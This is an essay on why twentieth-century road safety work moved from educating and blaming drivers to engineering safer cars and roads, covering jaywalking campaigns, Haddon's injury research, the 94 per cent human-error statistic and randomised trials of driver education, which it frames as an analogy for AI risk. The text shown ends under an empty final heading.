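# Why road safety moved away from educating drivers first, and what that implies for AI risk

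## How did drivers come to be held responsible for road deaths?

For much of the twentieth century, governments in the United States and other countries that adopted the car early, along with the clubs, companies and councils that worked with them, tried to reduce road deaths and injuries mainly by changing how people behaved. Schools and motoring clubs taught road users to be careful, campaigns warned them, and police and courts punished those who took no notice. From the 1960s, governments put more of their effort into changing cars and roads so that ordinary mistakes would kill less often.

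People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice. A developer trains an AI model, a deployer builds it into a product or service, and a user works with the result. Like a car maker, the developer settles much of how the product behaves before anyone uses it, but many of the mistakes happen during use, as they do with cars. The history of road safety is therefore worth searching for evidence about where safety efforts are effective.

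### Some terms

A crash is an event in which a car hits another car, a tree or a person. Older documents use the word "accident". An injury is the harm to a body that may follow. The distinction matters because a seat belt can prevent an injury but not a crash.

Exposure is how much people do the risky thing, which on the roads usually means the distance they drive or the number of licensed drivers. According to Richard Weingroff's *President Dwight D. Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, an official history from the Federal Highway Administration, traffic killed 33,500 Americans in 1946 and 38,000 in 1952. Over the same years, deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles (a vehicle-mile is one vehicle driven one mile) fell from 9.7 to 7.3, because Americans were driving about 50% farther. President Harry Truman announced both progress and disaster, and a politician could honestly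 have made either claim.

Relative risk is the risk in a treated group divided by the risk in a comparison group. If 8 in 100 trained novices crash in their first year and 10 in 100 untrained novices do, the relative risk is 0.8. A value of 1 means the two groups have the same risk.

Road safety work is traditionally divided into three Es: engineering, education and enforcement. An education-first strategy relies mainly on teaching, warning or persuading users to behave safely. A government can endorse all three Es and still put education first, as the American government more or less did in the 1950s.

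### The fast car and the jaywalker

People blamed drivers for road deaths from the start, though not at first for carelessness. The historian of technology Peter Norton (2007), in *Street Rivals*, estimates that well over 210,000 Americans died in traffic between 1920 and 1929, three or four times the toll of the previous decade. About three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Most city people thought of the street as a public space where walkers and children at play had every right to be, and judges and juries tended to agree. On that view, a fast car was out of place however skilled its driver.

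People therefore asked for remedies that restricted cars. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was ten miles per hour. Police could hardly enforce such limits, so letter writers and then officials called for governors, devices that stop a car from exceeding a set speed. In a survey of police chiefs in the mid-1920s, 318 favoured compulsory governors and 161 opposed them.

In 1920 Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned colleagues that bad publicity over casualties would bring nearly unbearable restrictions, and said they had to persuade city people that streets were for vehicles. Factory owners had already done something similar. New workmen's compensation laws had made them responsible for industrial accidents, and they responded in part with safety posters about "Otto Nobetter", a fool who maimed himself every week. The posters put some of the responsibility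 back on the workers.

The equivalent figure on the street was the jaywalker. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and Midwesterners had used the word to insult people who did not know how to walk in a city. During city safety weeks, reformers and motoring groups applied it to anyone who crossed the street outside a crossing. In 1921, Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids, Michigan, handed out cards telling pedestrians that they were jaywalking. Campaigners in San Francisco pulled pedestrians into mock outdoor courtrooms. A parade in New York featured a slow Model T repeatedly bumping a clown.

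In 1923, more than a tenth of Cincinnati's residents, 42,000 people, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring cars to have governors that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. Local car interests paid for a large "vote no" campaign, and the measure lost by about seven to one. Cincinnati had voted on building safety into the car, whatever its driver did, four decades before Congress passed the vehicle safety law of 1966. Norton argues that the scare over this ordinance, more than any other event, convinced "motordom" (the car interests' name for themselves) that it had to change what people thought a street was for.

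The carmakers' trade body, the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, sent newspapers blank accident forms, collected the completed ones, decided who was to blame and mailed back the statistics. Before the first forms had come in, George Graham, the car executive behind the scheme, announced that they would show the pedestrian at fault in most cases. By November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, was complaining that it had become the fashion to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents, and he suspected a smoke screen. Norton found 119 articles using the word in five large newspapers in all the years through 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone.

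Graham's remark is very strong evidence of motive, but the effect on opinion is harder to establish. Norton concedes that nobody can prove car advertising shaped the editorial line of the two friendliest papers he discusses, and the editors in Los Angeles may simply have shared their readers' sympathies.

Los Angeles also provided the method that other cities copied. Its 1925 traffic code set fines for jaywalking, but the Automobile Club of Southern California persuaded the city to delay enforcement and run publicity first, including nightly talks on every local radio station. When enforcement began, police mostly blew whistles at jaywalkers and let onlookers laugh at them. E. B. Lefferts, who ran the campaign for the club, thought ridicule worked far better than anything else.

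Motoring groups did not defend every driver. In 1922 the American Automobile Association (AAA) offered 25 dollars for the best insulting name for a reckless motorist, and "flivverboob" won. According to Norton, the clubs feared that the worst drivers would provoke rules for all the others. I think this is how the modern idea of the careless driver began, as one of a minority whom respectable motorists could disown. By the late 1920s either a driver or a pedestrian could be blamed, as long as the fault lay in a person's conduct and nobody reopened the debate about fast cars.

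### Conferences, licences and classrooms

National policy followed the same pattern. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called a first national conference on road safety in 1924. It recommended stronger licensing requirements for new drivers and stricter enforcement of traffic laws, according to Transportation History's *A First of a Kind Highway Safety Conference Takes Place in Washington* (2021). The report of the second National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1926) lists the bodies that helped to organise and pay for it: the AAA, the car makers' chamber, casualty insurers, railways, taxi owners and the National Safety Council, which industrialists had founded in 1913. An insurance executive had chaired the 1924 committee on education. Graham chaired the committee on public relations, which also steered the work of the second conference.

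Hoover admitted how little anyone knew. About 23,900 people had died on the roads in 1925, and his committee on causes reported that it could not accurately weigh human factors against mechanical ones. He still asked for drastic penalties for wilful violators. His evidence was that the accident hazard was 25 to 30 per cent lower in states with modern motor laws. This comparison is weak because those states probably also differed in their roads, traffic and policing.

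By the late 1920s, Norton writes, the AAA led the field in classroom safety teaching. In Detroit in 1925, 1,300 schoolchildren watched a pupil jury convict a twelve-year-old of jaywalking and sentence the child to a week of washing blackboards.

Lessons in driving itself came slightly later. Amos Neyhart of Penn State is usually credited with founding them, though MotorCities, a heritage organisation, dates a separate driver training course in Gilbert, Minnesota, to 1927. According to Neyhart's obituary in Education Week (1990), a drunk driver hit his parked car in 1931. Concerned that teenagers were driving without proper instruction, he began teaching high school volunteers, though it is not obvious that such lessons would have prevented the crash. Formal courses followed in 1933. Neyhart had a wider reach than the Gilbert course. He trained other teachers, and *High Schools Will Give Courses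 in Driving*, a newspaper article of the time in Utah Digital Newspapers, describes him travelling the country on leave from his college to run the AAA's safe driving programme.

Driver licensing developed more slowly than driver education. In 1946 Truman told a White House safety conference that in his own state, Missouri, anyone could buy a driving licence for 25 cents at the corner drugstore. As a senator he had tried to pass a federal licensing law, but the House stopped it because members thought the states should control the highways. These limits on federal power deserve as much weight as the lobbying in explaining why drivers were held responsible. The federal government could not license drivers or, as Weingroff notes, require manufacturers to design safer vehicles, so a president who wanted to reduce road deaths could do little beyond funding roads and urging others to act.

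### Safe Driving Day

Truman's conferences produced an Action Program whose seven points covered uniform traffic laws, accident records, school safety teaching, enforcement, road engineering, licensing with vehicle inspection, and publicity. None of them, in Weingroff's summary, mentions the design of new cars. Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, appointed a committee of business leaders to work on the problem, led by Harlow Curtice, the president of General Motors. Curtice later raised private money to pay the staff director of its successor, the President's Action Committee for Traffic Safety. A policy that treated drivers' habits as the problem required very little of General Motors.

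The committee's best-known idea was a day without a traffic accident anywhere in the country. Weingroff reports in *A Moment in Time* that 51 people died on the first such day, 15 December 1954, after ten days of publicity, against 60 on the matching Wednesday of 1953. A daily count of about 60 varies by seven or eight either way through chance alone, so a gap of nine between two days could easily be chance. Injuries fell from 1,807 to 966, which is too large a drop to be chance, but one pair of days is not enough to separate the campaign's effect from the weather's. The next year the organisers ran a 21-day campaign around the day, and 89 people died on it, against 81 on the comparable day of 1954. Deaths over the 21 days were lower than the year before, but deaths for December as a whole rose 12 per cent, and the committee dropped the event.

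None of this did much to change the underlying view. In September 1955 the National Safety Council's magazine described the new safety features on the coming year's cars and concluded that a complete solution still depended on the individual, whether driving or walking.

Other countries went the same way without an identical lobby. In *The History of Road Safety*, Watson and Fleiter describe Australian posters, films, songs and radio serials that urged drivers to be cautious and courteous, and say that such education and enforcement rested on opinion and guesswork until the 1960s. In 1968 the Australian Medical Association said there was no real evidence that the propaganda had any significant effect on accidents. *The paradigm shift to Safe System*, from the World Road Association (PIARC), finds the same emphasis across richer countries in the 1950s and 1960s and identifies the faulty reasoning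 behind it. Policymakers saw that human error contributed to most crashes (people often put the share above 90 per cent) and inferred that educating and training road users would deal with the problem. But even if mistakes start nearly every crash, lessons can still be a poor way to prevent deaths.

By Weingroff's figures, the death rate fell from 6.65 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1953 to 5.06 in 1960, which defenders of the campaigns could cite in their favor. But roads and cars also changed over those years, so the decline is weak evidence that the slogans worked.

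### Norton's four periods

Norton's later article *Four Paradigms* (2015) places this history in a longer scheme, dividing American traffic safety into four roughly sequential periods, each with its own idea of what the problem was. *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, a briefing from a road safety centre at the University of North Carolina, gives dates and summaries for the periods.

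- **Safety First, 1900s to 1920s.** Drivers bore the responsibility, and when a car struck a pedestrian the blame went to the driver. This is the world of ten-mile-an-hour limits and the Cincinnati petition.
- **Control, 1920s to 1960s.** Experts now thought the three Es could prevent crashes. The offenders were reckless drivers, jaywalkers and badly designed roads, and speed was acceptable under the right conditions.
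- **Crashworthiness, 1960s to 1980s.** With annual deaths passing 50,000, reformers argued that the three Es were not enough and that vehicles had to protect people when crashes happened. Seat belts and airbags belong here.
- **Responsibility, 1980s onwards.** Attention swung back towards the driver, this time with behaviour campaigns that drew on public health, and with changes to streets that slow traffic.

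Norton offers the scheme for other historians to borrow, modify or replace. He proposes it partly because people misjudge past eras by applying later standards. For instance, they may assume that because Americans in the 1920s did not ask for airbags, they did not mind the deaths.

The shift from blaming drivers to fixing cars was uneven. UNC describes the Responsibility period as a course correction after a strong focus on vehicle design, when a revived emphasis on driver responsibility was added to what the Crashworthiness period had built. Watson and Fleiter see the period more favourably, as an early form of the idea that everyone involved in the road system shares responsibility for safety. On either reading, the United States kept asking drivers to behave well while adding protections that do not depend on it, so "abandoned" is too strong a word for what happened to driver education.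 The National Safety Council's *Road Safety Evolution* still advertises a course for young drivers that emphasises personal responsibility.

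## Why did injury researchers stop concentrating on the driver's mistake?

Campaigners for crashworthy cars in the 1960s could draw on two decades of research into how people get hurt. Road safety officials had usually asked who caused a crash, but injury researchers asked what had injured the people in it and where someone could most easily have prevented the injury. If a driver falls asleep and hits a tree, the driver caused the crash, but a rigid steering column may have caused the fatal wound. A car maker can redesign the column, whereas nobody has found a way to keep every tired driver awake.

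### People who survived long falls

While investigating air crashes in the First World War, the American inventor Hugh De Haven noticed that many of the injuries were caused by objects inside the aircraft that a designer could have moved or changed. He later dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet, and then collected newspaper reports of people who had survived long falls. In 1942 he published an analysis of eight such cases, with falls of 50 to 150 feet. Ignoring air resistance, people who fall those distances land at roughly 60 to 110 km/h. *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care* (Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues, 2011) describes these people as having escaped serious injury. De Haven concluded that the outcome depended on the type of force and how it spread across the body.

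The average deceleration of a body in a crash is v²/2d, where v is its speed at impact and d is the distance over which it stops. At 50 km/h, a head that stops within 5 centimetres undergoes about 200 times the acceleration of gravity, compared with about 20 times if it stops over 50 centimetres. Susan Baker and William Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, cite the Air Force doctor John Paul Stapp, who went from 632 miles per hour to zero in 1.4 seconds while strapped in. His average deceleration was also about 20 times gravity, and he suffered no permanent injury.

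De Haven wanted to know how much force a human body can bear. If people could tolerate only small forces, redesigning cars and aircraft would save very few of them. A single survivor proves that a body can bear a given impact, so eight fall survivors found in newspapers were useful evidence. They cannot show how often people survive such falls, because reporters favor unusual survivals.

Haddon, a public health physician who in 1966 became the first head of the US government's road safety agency, took this work much further. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, Haddon (1980) credits De Haven with the first competent papers on how injuries happen, at a time when nearly everyone else was looking for faults in the people involved. Haddon concluded that a substantial majority of the people killed in vehicles would have lived, often without injury, if the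 vehicles had packaged them properly. The eight falls De Haven studied could not support so strong a claim by themselves, and whether it holds depends heavily on how fast the vehicles were going.

### Energy as the cause of injury

In 1949 the epidemiologist John Gordon pointed out that injuries, like infectious diseases, have outbreaks, seasons and groups at higher risk. Epidemiologists explain an infection by the interaction of a host (the person who falls ill), an agent (the germ) and an environment. Gordon applied this model to injuries but, according to Haddon, he picked the wrong agent, comparing the germ to objects such as a loose board in a house. The malaria parasite is present in every case of malaria, but many injuries involve no loose board.

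In 1961 James Gibson, a psychologist at Cornell University, identified the agent of injury as energy. He argued that a living body can be injured only by an exchange of energy, which must be mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon says he reached essentially the same idea independently three months later. He added some less neat cases, such as drowning and carbon monoxide poisoning, in which something interferes with the body's own use of energy. On this account, a moving car carries mechanical energy to its victim roughly as a mosquito carries a parasite. Engineers can therefore reduce the energy, block its path or spread it out without knowing why the driver made a mistake.

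The energy of a moving car is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. The same car carries (50/30)², or about 2.8 times, as much energy at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h, although it is only two-thirds faster. Hitting a wall at 30 km/h is like falling about 3.5 metres, and at 50 km/h almost 10. Higher speed also makes a crash more likely, according to *The Transport System and Transport Policy* (2023), so reducing speed makes crashes both rarer and less severe. Sweden later based speed limits on what a body can survive.

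### Active and passive measures

In the early 1960s Haddon began to sort safety measures by how much the people they protect have to do. Active measures, such as manual seat belts, work only if each person uses them, while passive measures, such as airbags, work without any action by the people they protect. In Baker and Haddon's example, a city can purify its drinking water or tell every household to boil it.

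Haddon argued that passive measures deserved priority because public health agencies had consistently found them more effective. He was generalising from experience with other diseases and did not present a trial to support the claim. Baker and Haddon did have some early evidence on seat belts. Some 1974 cars would not start until the people in front had completed a sequence of steps that included handling their belts. About half the drivers of these cars wore belts, against about a quarter in cars without this feature. The design of a car can therefore change what drivers do, though many still drove unbelted.

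Passive measures have drawbacks too. Somebody has to pay for them in advance, and if carmakers fit a device only to new models, it takes many years to reach most of the cars on the road.

Haddon also thought that concentrating on individuals usually led people to blame the victim, and that car makers had used this to avoid providing better protection. He was by then president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, and insurers had money at stake in the dispute. That doesn't affect the physics, but his charge about the car makers' motives needs independent support, and Norton's research on the 1920s provides some.

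### One crash, nine places to intervene

Haddon's best-known tool is a table now called the Haddon matrix. Its rows are the phases before, during and after the harmful event, and its columns are the human, the vehicle and the environment. He often divided the environment into physical and social surroundings, and he added a final row for the resulting damage to people and property and its cost.

Suppose a tired driver on a two-lane country road drifts over the centre line and hits an oncoming car. Head-on crashes are a useful example because, in the data that PIARC's *Road Safety Manual* discusses, they account for more deaths than a count of severe crashes would suggest. Each cell below gives one measure that could have changed the outcome.

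| Phase | People | Vehicle | Road and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | The driver stops to rest | The car warns the driver, or steers back, when it drifts | A barrier or wide median keeps the two directions apart |
| During the crash | Everyone in both cars wears a belt | Airbags and a yielding steering column cushion the drivers | A lower speed limit means that the cars meet with less energy |
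| After the crash | Somebody at the scene controls bleeding | The fuel system does not leak and catch fire | An ambulance comes quickly and drives to a hospital that specialises in severe injuries |

The driver's tiredness is directly relevant to only one of the nine cells in Haddon's matrix. An investigator who wrote "driver fell asleep" on the crash report would be right but would have recorded almost nothing about the other eight. Still, the number of cells does not show where a government should spend its money. Haddon described the matrix as an aid to judgement and warned that it gives no formula for particular cases.

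He also drew up ten general strategies, which he first published in full in 1970. They can be grouped into five pairs:

- Avoid creating the hazard, or create less of it. Lower vehicle speeds belong here.
- Prevent its release, or slow the release down. Brakes do the latter.
- Keep the hazard and the people apart, by time and distance or by a physical barrier. Pavements and guardrails are examples.
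- Change the hazard itself, or make people more resistant. A road agency can install poles that break away when a car hits them, and a doctor can treat brittle bones.
- Start to counter the damage quickly, then repair what remains. This covers rescue, surgery and rehabilitation.

Teaching drivers could serve some of Haddon's ten strategies, since a good driver slows down and keeps a safe distance. But Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, note that most of the ten point towards changes in the environment that protect whole populations without requiring them to do anything. Haddon had in effect made education one option among many.

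### What the 94 per cent figure measured

In 1979, Indiana University researchers led by John Treat, who had investigated more than 2,000 crashes for the US Department of Transportation, reported that human factors played some part in nearly 93 per cent of them. This seemed to support keeping the emphasis on drivers. In *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, Smith (2013) lists the study first among the sources for the claim that human error plays a part in about 90 per cent of crashes, and calls that claim a fine place to start a discussion but a bad place to end it.

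*Crash Causation, Countermeasures, and Policy Implications* (Shinar, 2019) cites the study's finding that people contributed to 93 per cent of crashes, the environment to 34 per cent and vehicles to 13 per cent. These figures total 140 per cent because the investigators could name more than one cause for each crash. Quoting only the 93 per cent leaves out the road's part in many of those crashes.

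The American government's figure of 94 per cent comes from a later survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which Haddon had once led under an earlier name. Its investigators went to crash scenes between July 2005 and December 2007 and normally assigned one "critical reason" to each crash. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015) describes this as the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact, and often the last failure in a chain. From a weighted sample of 5,470 crashes, the agency estimated that the critical reason lay with a driver in 94 per cent, with a vehicle in 2 per cent and with the environment in 2 per cent, and was unknown in the remaining 2 per cent.

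A rule that selects the last failure before a crash will nearly always select a person, because drivers act until the moment of impact, while the road agency made its decisions years earlier. A driver who takes a bend too fast is recorded as making a decision error, however badly the bend was designed. In the survey, road design was the critical reason in an estimated 1,000 of 2,189,000 crashes. Investigators also looked at the vehicles only from the outside, so they could easily miss hidden faults. When Shinar tabulates the same survey and allows several causes per crash, the environment's share rises from 2 to 33 per cent.

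NHTSA warned in the 2015 document against reading the critical reason as the cause of a crash or as an assignment of fault, but officials did so anyway. In January 2018 the US Transportation Secretary, Elaine Chao, said on television that 94 per cent of accidents occur "because of human error", according to Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020). Officials often quoted the number when promoting automated cars, as if removing the driver would remove nearly all crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, a large reduction but well short of 94 per cent.

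In January 2022, Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport disasters, criticized the 94 percent statistic. TTNews' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading* quotes her objection that it "relieves everybody else of responsibility", including the Department of Transportation. NHTSA promised to change the wording, and Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022) reports that it removed the figure from its materials within days. But Homendy's own board has also tended to attribute accidents to people. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, cites a 2009 study by Holden in which the board had done so in 26 of 27 investigations.

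### Who decides what counts as normal?

Shinar, who studies driver behaviour, lists six crash studies from 1975 to 2016 in which the share of crashes attributed to human factors ranges from 88 to 99 per cent. The agreement is impressive because the studies come from several countries and used different methods, but he asks whether it reflects the crashes themselves or the investigators' mindset. In *Crash causes, countermeasures, and safety policy implications* (2019), he attributes the 90 per cent figure to a "threshold bias", meaning that investigators blame a driver for a much smaller departure from normal than they require to blame a road or a car.

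Shinar imagines a 50-year-old in a 2002 Toyota Yaris who leaves an old country road on a bend at 90 km/h. What failed depends on what counts as normal. The driver failed if a normal driver is always alert, the Yaris failed if a normal car has the best safety technology available in 2018, and the road failed if a normal road meets modern standards. Shinar also mentions an analysis of 148 crashes in Oxfordshire from 1937. The police attributed 99 per cent of them to people, while an engineering assessment found road defects in 76 per cent. Both could be correct, since most crashes have several causes.

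Baker and Haddon report that most pedestrians who died in Baltimore were very young, elderly or drunk. In Rio de Janeiro most were sober adults of working age, and their death rate was about 20 times the rate for the same group in Baltimore. Baker and Haddon attribute part of the difference to more dangerous streets. But these rates are per head of population, and people in Rio may have walked more, which would raise their exposure to traffic.

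The human-error figure is still in use. The National Academies' *What Causes Roadway Crashes?* (2024) cites a 2023 analysis of newer American data in which more than 95 per cent of crashes involved a human factor or error. It also treats the 1979 study as support for the view that better vehicles and infrastructure would not solve most crashes. That conclusion does not follow from the study. It is also doubtful because, according to the same chapter, about 30 per cent of the errors reflect roads and traffic arrangements that demand more than people can manage.

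### Why the commonest cause may be a poor target

A crash usually needs several conditions at once, so removing any one of them can prevent it or make it survivable. How often a condition appears in crashes does not determine how easy it is to remove. The number of lives a measure saves is the number of deaths it could affect multiplied by the proportion it prevents.

Suppose that 94 of every 100 road deaths follow a driver's mistake, and that a driving course prevents 2 per cent of those 94. The course saves about two lives. A change to cars that is relevant to only 40 of the 100 deaths, but prevents a quarter of those 40, saves ten. These numbers are invented, and with others the course would save more lives than the change to cars. If it prevented 20 per cent of the 94 deaths, for example, it would save about 19 lives. Counting mistakes therefore cannot settle which approach is better,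 because the answer depends on how effective the measures are.

Haddon compared injuries to polio. Before the vaccine, health officials tried to keep children away from swimming pools, and a policy aimed only at behaviour would have kept closing pools. Vaccination worked later in the chain of events and did not require families to change their habits permanently. Baker and Haddon make the same argument for airbags and guardrails, which can protect people whether the crash began with a drunk driver, an inexperienced one, a burst tyre or ice.

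Studying causes can still help. Knowing that drivers often fall asleep, engineers cut grooves along the edges of roads to wake them with noise. But specialists disagree about how much such knowledge helps. In the editorial *Crash causation, countermeasures, and policy* (2024), Shinar and the road safety researcher Ezra Hauer ask whether in-depth studies of crash causes are helpful at all, and report that the contributors to their collection often reach different conclusions.

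Haddon never ruled out measures aimed at individuals. He wrote that they should be judged, like all other measures, by how much they reduced the harm to society. Alcohol shows why he could not rule them out, since by Baker and Haddon's account, between half and three-quarters of the drivers who died in crashes they had apparently caused had been drinking. By Haddon's criterion, a driving course deserves public money if the people who take it go on to have fewer deaths and injuries than similar people who do not, and finding that out requires a trial.

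## Does driver education reduce crashes?

For about twenty years, research seemed to show that driver education reduced crashes. From the early 1940s, American researchers compared drivers who had taken a course with drivers who had not. By 1964 a reviewer named Allgaier had listed 30 such studies, most of which reported fewer crashes among the course-takers. The insurer Allstate began giving course-takers a discount in 1952. In 1966 Congress made driver education a priority for federal safety money, and by 1967 about 1.3 million students were taking it at nearly 12,000 public high schools. The standard course was 30 hours in a classroom and 6 hours behind the wheel.

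Most of those studies were weak evidence because they compared students who chose to take a course with students who chose not to, and cautious people are more likely to choose one, as Williams, Preusser and Ledingham (2009) explain in *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum*. In 1969, McGuire and Kersh showed that course-takers were more often girls, came from richer families and went on to drive fewer miles, according to Farmer and Wells (2015), in *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training*. Such students would probably have crashed less even without lessons. Allstate's discount still made sense, because an insurer only needs to know who crashes less, but a government that pays for lessons needs to know whether they reduce crashes.

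### The DeKalb County trial

To settle the question, NHTSA spent more than $4 million on a trial that ran from 1977 to 1983. Researchers broke driving down into more than 1,700 behaviours and asked safety experts to rate the importance of each. They built the Safe Performance Curriculum from those rated moderately or highly important. It took more than 70 hours, in classrooms and simulators, on a closed course and on the road, some of it at night. The Pre-Driver Licensing Curriculum took about 20 hours, only one of them on the road, and taught little more than students needed to pass the driving test. Specially recruited instructors taught both courses, so that better teachers could not explain a difference in results.

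The researchers recruited 16,338 high school students in DeKalb County, Georgia, who said they wanted a licence as soon as possible. They grouped the students by sex, school grades and family background, then randomly assigned 5,464 to the long course, 5,430 to the short one, and 5,444 to a control group that received no formal course. The control students presumably learned from family and friends, so the trial compared professional lessons with informal teaching rather than no teaching at all.

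The counts in the table combine the two courses and come from *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane. The last row is the crash count divided by the licence count.

| | Assigned to a course | Control group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 10,894 | 5,444 | |
| Students who got a licence | 9,510 (87%) | 4,588 (84.3%) | 1.04 |
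| Students who crashed as a driver | 3,000 | 1,456 | |
| Crashed, as a share of all students | 27.5% | 26.7% | 1.03 |
| Crashed, as a share of licensed students | 31.5% | 31.7% | 0.99 |

Across all students, the relative risk of crashing was 1.03, with a 95 per cent interval (roughly the range of true values that fit the data) of 0.98 to 1.09. The courses may have had no effect, or they may have raised the number of students who crashed by as much as 9 per cent, but they are unlikely to have reduced it by more than about 2 per cent.

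Among students with licences, the two groups crashed about equally often. If each group had 10,000 students, the courses would put about 300 more students on the road. If 31.5 per cent of those crashed, that would add about 95 to the number of students who crashed. Trained drivers crashed slightly less often, which would remove about 16. The net rise is about 79 students, and earlier licensing accounts for all of it. The rise in crashes is small enough to be chance, but the rise in licensing is not, since its interval runs from 1.02 to 1.05.

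This sum is approximate because the researchers counted licences soon after the course but crashes over two to four years. More of the control students had probably started driving by the end of that period.

### Crashes per student or per licensed driver?

In 1986 Lund, Williams and Zador reanalysed the DeKalb records and found that students assigned to the long course had a significantly greater hazard of crashing, and of committing traffic violations, than comparable control students. Neither course reduced crashes per student, even in the first six months when students could hold a licence. A hazard is a rate over time, so it reflects how early students crash as well as whether they do. That may be why the result looks worse than the ratio of 1.03, which also averages in the short course.

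Defenders of the courses prefer to count crashes per licensed driver. On that measure, students who had taken either course crashed less than the control students for the first six months, though not afterwards. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2011 reanalysis that puts the reduction at 13.1 per cent. If that is right, the lessons helped novices during their most dangerous months, and the extra crashes came from students getting their licences earlier, which many families want anyway.

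Williams and colleagues reject this reading, though Allan Williams also co-wrote the 1986 reanalysis and so was in effect defending his own work. They point out that the researchers assigned students to courses at random, but the students decided for themselves when to get a licence, so the licensed students in the two groups may have been different kinds of people. Licensed control students also reported driving more, which by itself would give them more crashes. And the 70-hour course did no better than the one of about 20 hours, which is hard to explain if professional teaching makes drivers safer.

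Peck (1996), in *Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education*, reviewed the DeKalb trial for California's motor vehicle department and also concluded that the lessons had increased teenage accidents by promoting earlier licensing. Peck argues more broadly that evaluators must define the unit of analysis carefully before they draw conclusions for policy. A school board deciding whether to offer a course should look at crashes per student, because its decision affects how many students drive. A parent whose child will start driving on a fixed date would want to know crashes per licensed driver, but the trial cannot provide a clean estimate. The remaining dispute is about a benefit that lasted at most six months.

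Some supporters add that nobody should blame a course for crashes that result from the state's decision to grant a licence. But states let younger teenagers drive after a course because they expect it to make them safer. If it doesn't, legislatures have to decide whether teenagers' mobility is worth the additional crashes, and few have debated driver education in those terms.

The effect on licensing was probably stronger in ordinary schools than in DeKalb, because the trial excluded students who were in no hurry to drive. Control students may also have got licences sooner because they saw friends on the courses getting theirs. When some high schools in Connecticut dropped driver education, licensing among 16- and 17-year-olds fell by 73 per cent and crashes fell substantially. Education Week (1981) covered a report that urged schools to abolish the courses for this reason.

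Driver education can also reduce crashes by deterring teenagers from getting licences. In 1993 Louisiana began requiring 15-year-olds who wanted a licence to take a 26-hour course that cost several hundred dollars, while 16-year-olds needed only six hours. About a third fewer 15-year-olds got licences, and crashes per 15-year-old fell by 11 to 20 per cent. Crashes per licensed 15-year-old rose, so the course apparently did not make them safer drivers.

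After DeKalb, NHTSA took driver education off its list of priority programmes, and federal funding shrank. Many schools dropped their courses, partly for financial reasons.

### Trials in Australia, New Zealand and Sweden

An Australian trial published in 1982 randomly assigned 779 male learners aged 17 to 19 to one of three courses or to no formal training. The trained drivers knew more about the law and safety, but the same share of trained and untrained drivers, 42 per cent, had at least one crash in the years after they got their licences. Roberts and Kwan calculate a relative risk of 1.01, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.23. Earlier licensing cannot explain the result because the researchers counted crashes from the date of the licence. The trial was small, though, and could have missed a reduction of 10 or 15 per cent.

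In New Zealand, researchers assigned 848 pupils aged 15 to 18 either to the Automobile Association's course or to learning however they liked. On average, trained boys got their licences 111 days after the trial began, and untrained boys after 300 days. For girls, the averages were 105 and 415 days. Within 18 months, 16 per cent of the trained pupils and 14.5 per cent of the untrained pupils had crashed. The relative risk was 1.10, with a very wide interval of 0.76 to 1.59.

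If those averages describe the whole groups, a trained pupil held a licence for about 440 of the 550 days, and an untrained one for between 130 and 250. Yet the trained pupils were only slightly more likely to crash. The course may have made each month of driving safer, which is the best argument for driver education in any of these trials. It is equally possible that pupils who rushed to get a licence then drove little. Only 123 pupils crashed, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

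A Swedish trial compared 17-year-olds taught only by their parents with others who also had professional lessons. The second group crashed significantly more in the first year and significantly less in the second, with no difference over the two years combined.

Roberts and Kwan concluded that nobody should offer driver education courses outside a randomised trial. They were especially worried about a British scheme in which driving examiners gave 50-minute talks in schools, largely about getting a licence. They estimated that if such talks raised the proportion of teenagers with licences by 2 per cent, about 27 more teenagers a year might die or suffer serious injuries.

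### Courses for people who already drive

Courses for qualified drivers test the teaching more directly, because they cannot lead people to get their licences earlier. In 2002 the sales representatives of the drug company AstraZeneca drove about 514 million kilometres, and road injuries made up 59 per cent of the company's injuries that led to lost working time. The company was already paying for driver education, and its head of occupational safety commissioned a review to find out whether it worked.

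*Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2008) covers 24 randomised trials, 23 of them from the United States, with more than 300,000 drivers in total. Twenty trials tested remedial education for drivers with bad records, and four tested advanced courses for drivers in general. The teaching ranged from an advisory letter to a series of classes. The pooled relative risk was 0.96 for traffic offences (interval 0.94 to 0.98), 0.98 for crashes (0.96 to 1.01) and 1.12 for crashes that caused injuries (0.88 to 1.41), though only four trials reported injury crashes.

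Ker and colleagues warn that the trials were of poor quality and that the published ones probably over-represent favourable results. These flaws would usually make education look better than it is, so they are a reason to doubt the small fall in offences, not to suspect a hidden benefit. The crash results hardly varied between trials, and no form of teaching did substantially better than the others, so there is little sign that pooling letters with classes hid a good course among many weak ones.

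A 2 per cent reduction in crashes, if real, could justify posting a letter, but not treating driver education as the main way to reduce deaths.

### Why lessons might not prevent crashes

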